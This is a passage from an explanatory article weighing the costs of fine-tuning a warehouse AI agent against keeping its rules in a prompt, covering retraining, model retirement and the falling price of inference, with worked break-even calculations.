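Changes in the warehouse can also make a tuned model out of date. Suppose the first training run costs $5,000 and each retraining costs $1,500, including tests. If the rules change every two months and the base model changes once a year, the developer retrains seven times and spends $15,500 in the first year. At 2 cents saved per call, the break-even point rises from 250,000 to 775,000 calls. At GPT-6.1 Terra's cached price, it is 15.5 million calls.

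Retraining should cover the old rules as well as the new one to limit forgetting. The developer therefore also has to keep the earlier data and correct any examples the change has made wrong. Leaving frequently changing details in the prompt avoids many of these retrainings.

A prompt needs upkeep too. Somebody has to notice when a rule changes, rewrite the notes and repeat the tests. A new base model may also respond differently to the same wording. Prompted agents, too, need a new model when the provider retires the old one. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most generally available models, and it planned to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after its release. But a developer can try the old notes on a new model the same day, whereas an adapter works only with the base model it was trained for.

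### Being overtaken by a newer model

Even if nothing in the warehouse changes, a newer general model may become cheaper or better than the tuned one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, according to figures from the same research quoted in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year.

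As prompting gets cheaper, training saves less. Let $S$ be what training would save in a year at today's prices. If the saving on each call shrinks 13-fold a year and the number of calls stays constant, the total saving, however long the model runs, is

$$\int_0^\infty S\cdot 13^{-t}\,dt = \frac{S}{\ln 13} \approx 0.39\,S.$$

That is less than five months of savings at today's prices. If prices fall 5-fold a year, it is about seven and a half months. Training that would take longer than that to pay for itself at today's prices may never do so.

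For example, a warehouse that makes 1,000 calls a day and pays 2 cents per call for the model to read its notes would recover $5,000 in training costs in 250 days if prices stayed the same. If prices fell 13-fold each year, it would save only about $2,850 in total. If the notes were cached at GPT-6.1 Terra's price, it would save $1 a day before any fall in prices.

This calculation is rough. Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching a given score in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost depends on both the number of tokens a model writes and the price per token, so the price of reading a fixed set of notes may fall more slowly. The prompted agent gets cheaper to run only if the developer keeps testing cheaper models and moving it to them. If the business grows, additional calls may offset part of the savings.

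A newer model still needs to be given the warehouse's undocumented rules, but it may apply them more reliably from a prompt, which removes one reason for fine-tuning. The logs, written rules and test cases remain useful with any model, so a developer who expects to switch models often should spend money on those before fine-tuning.
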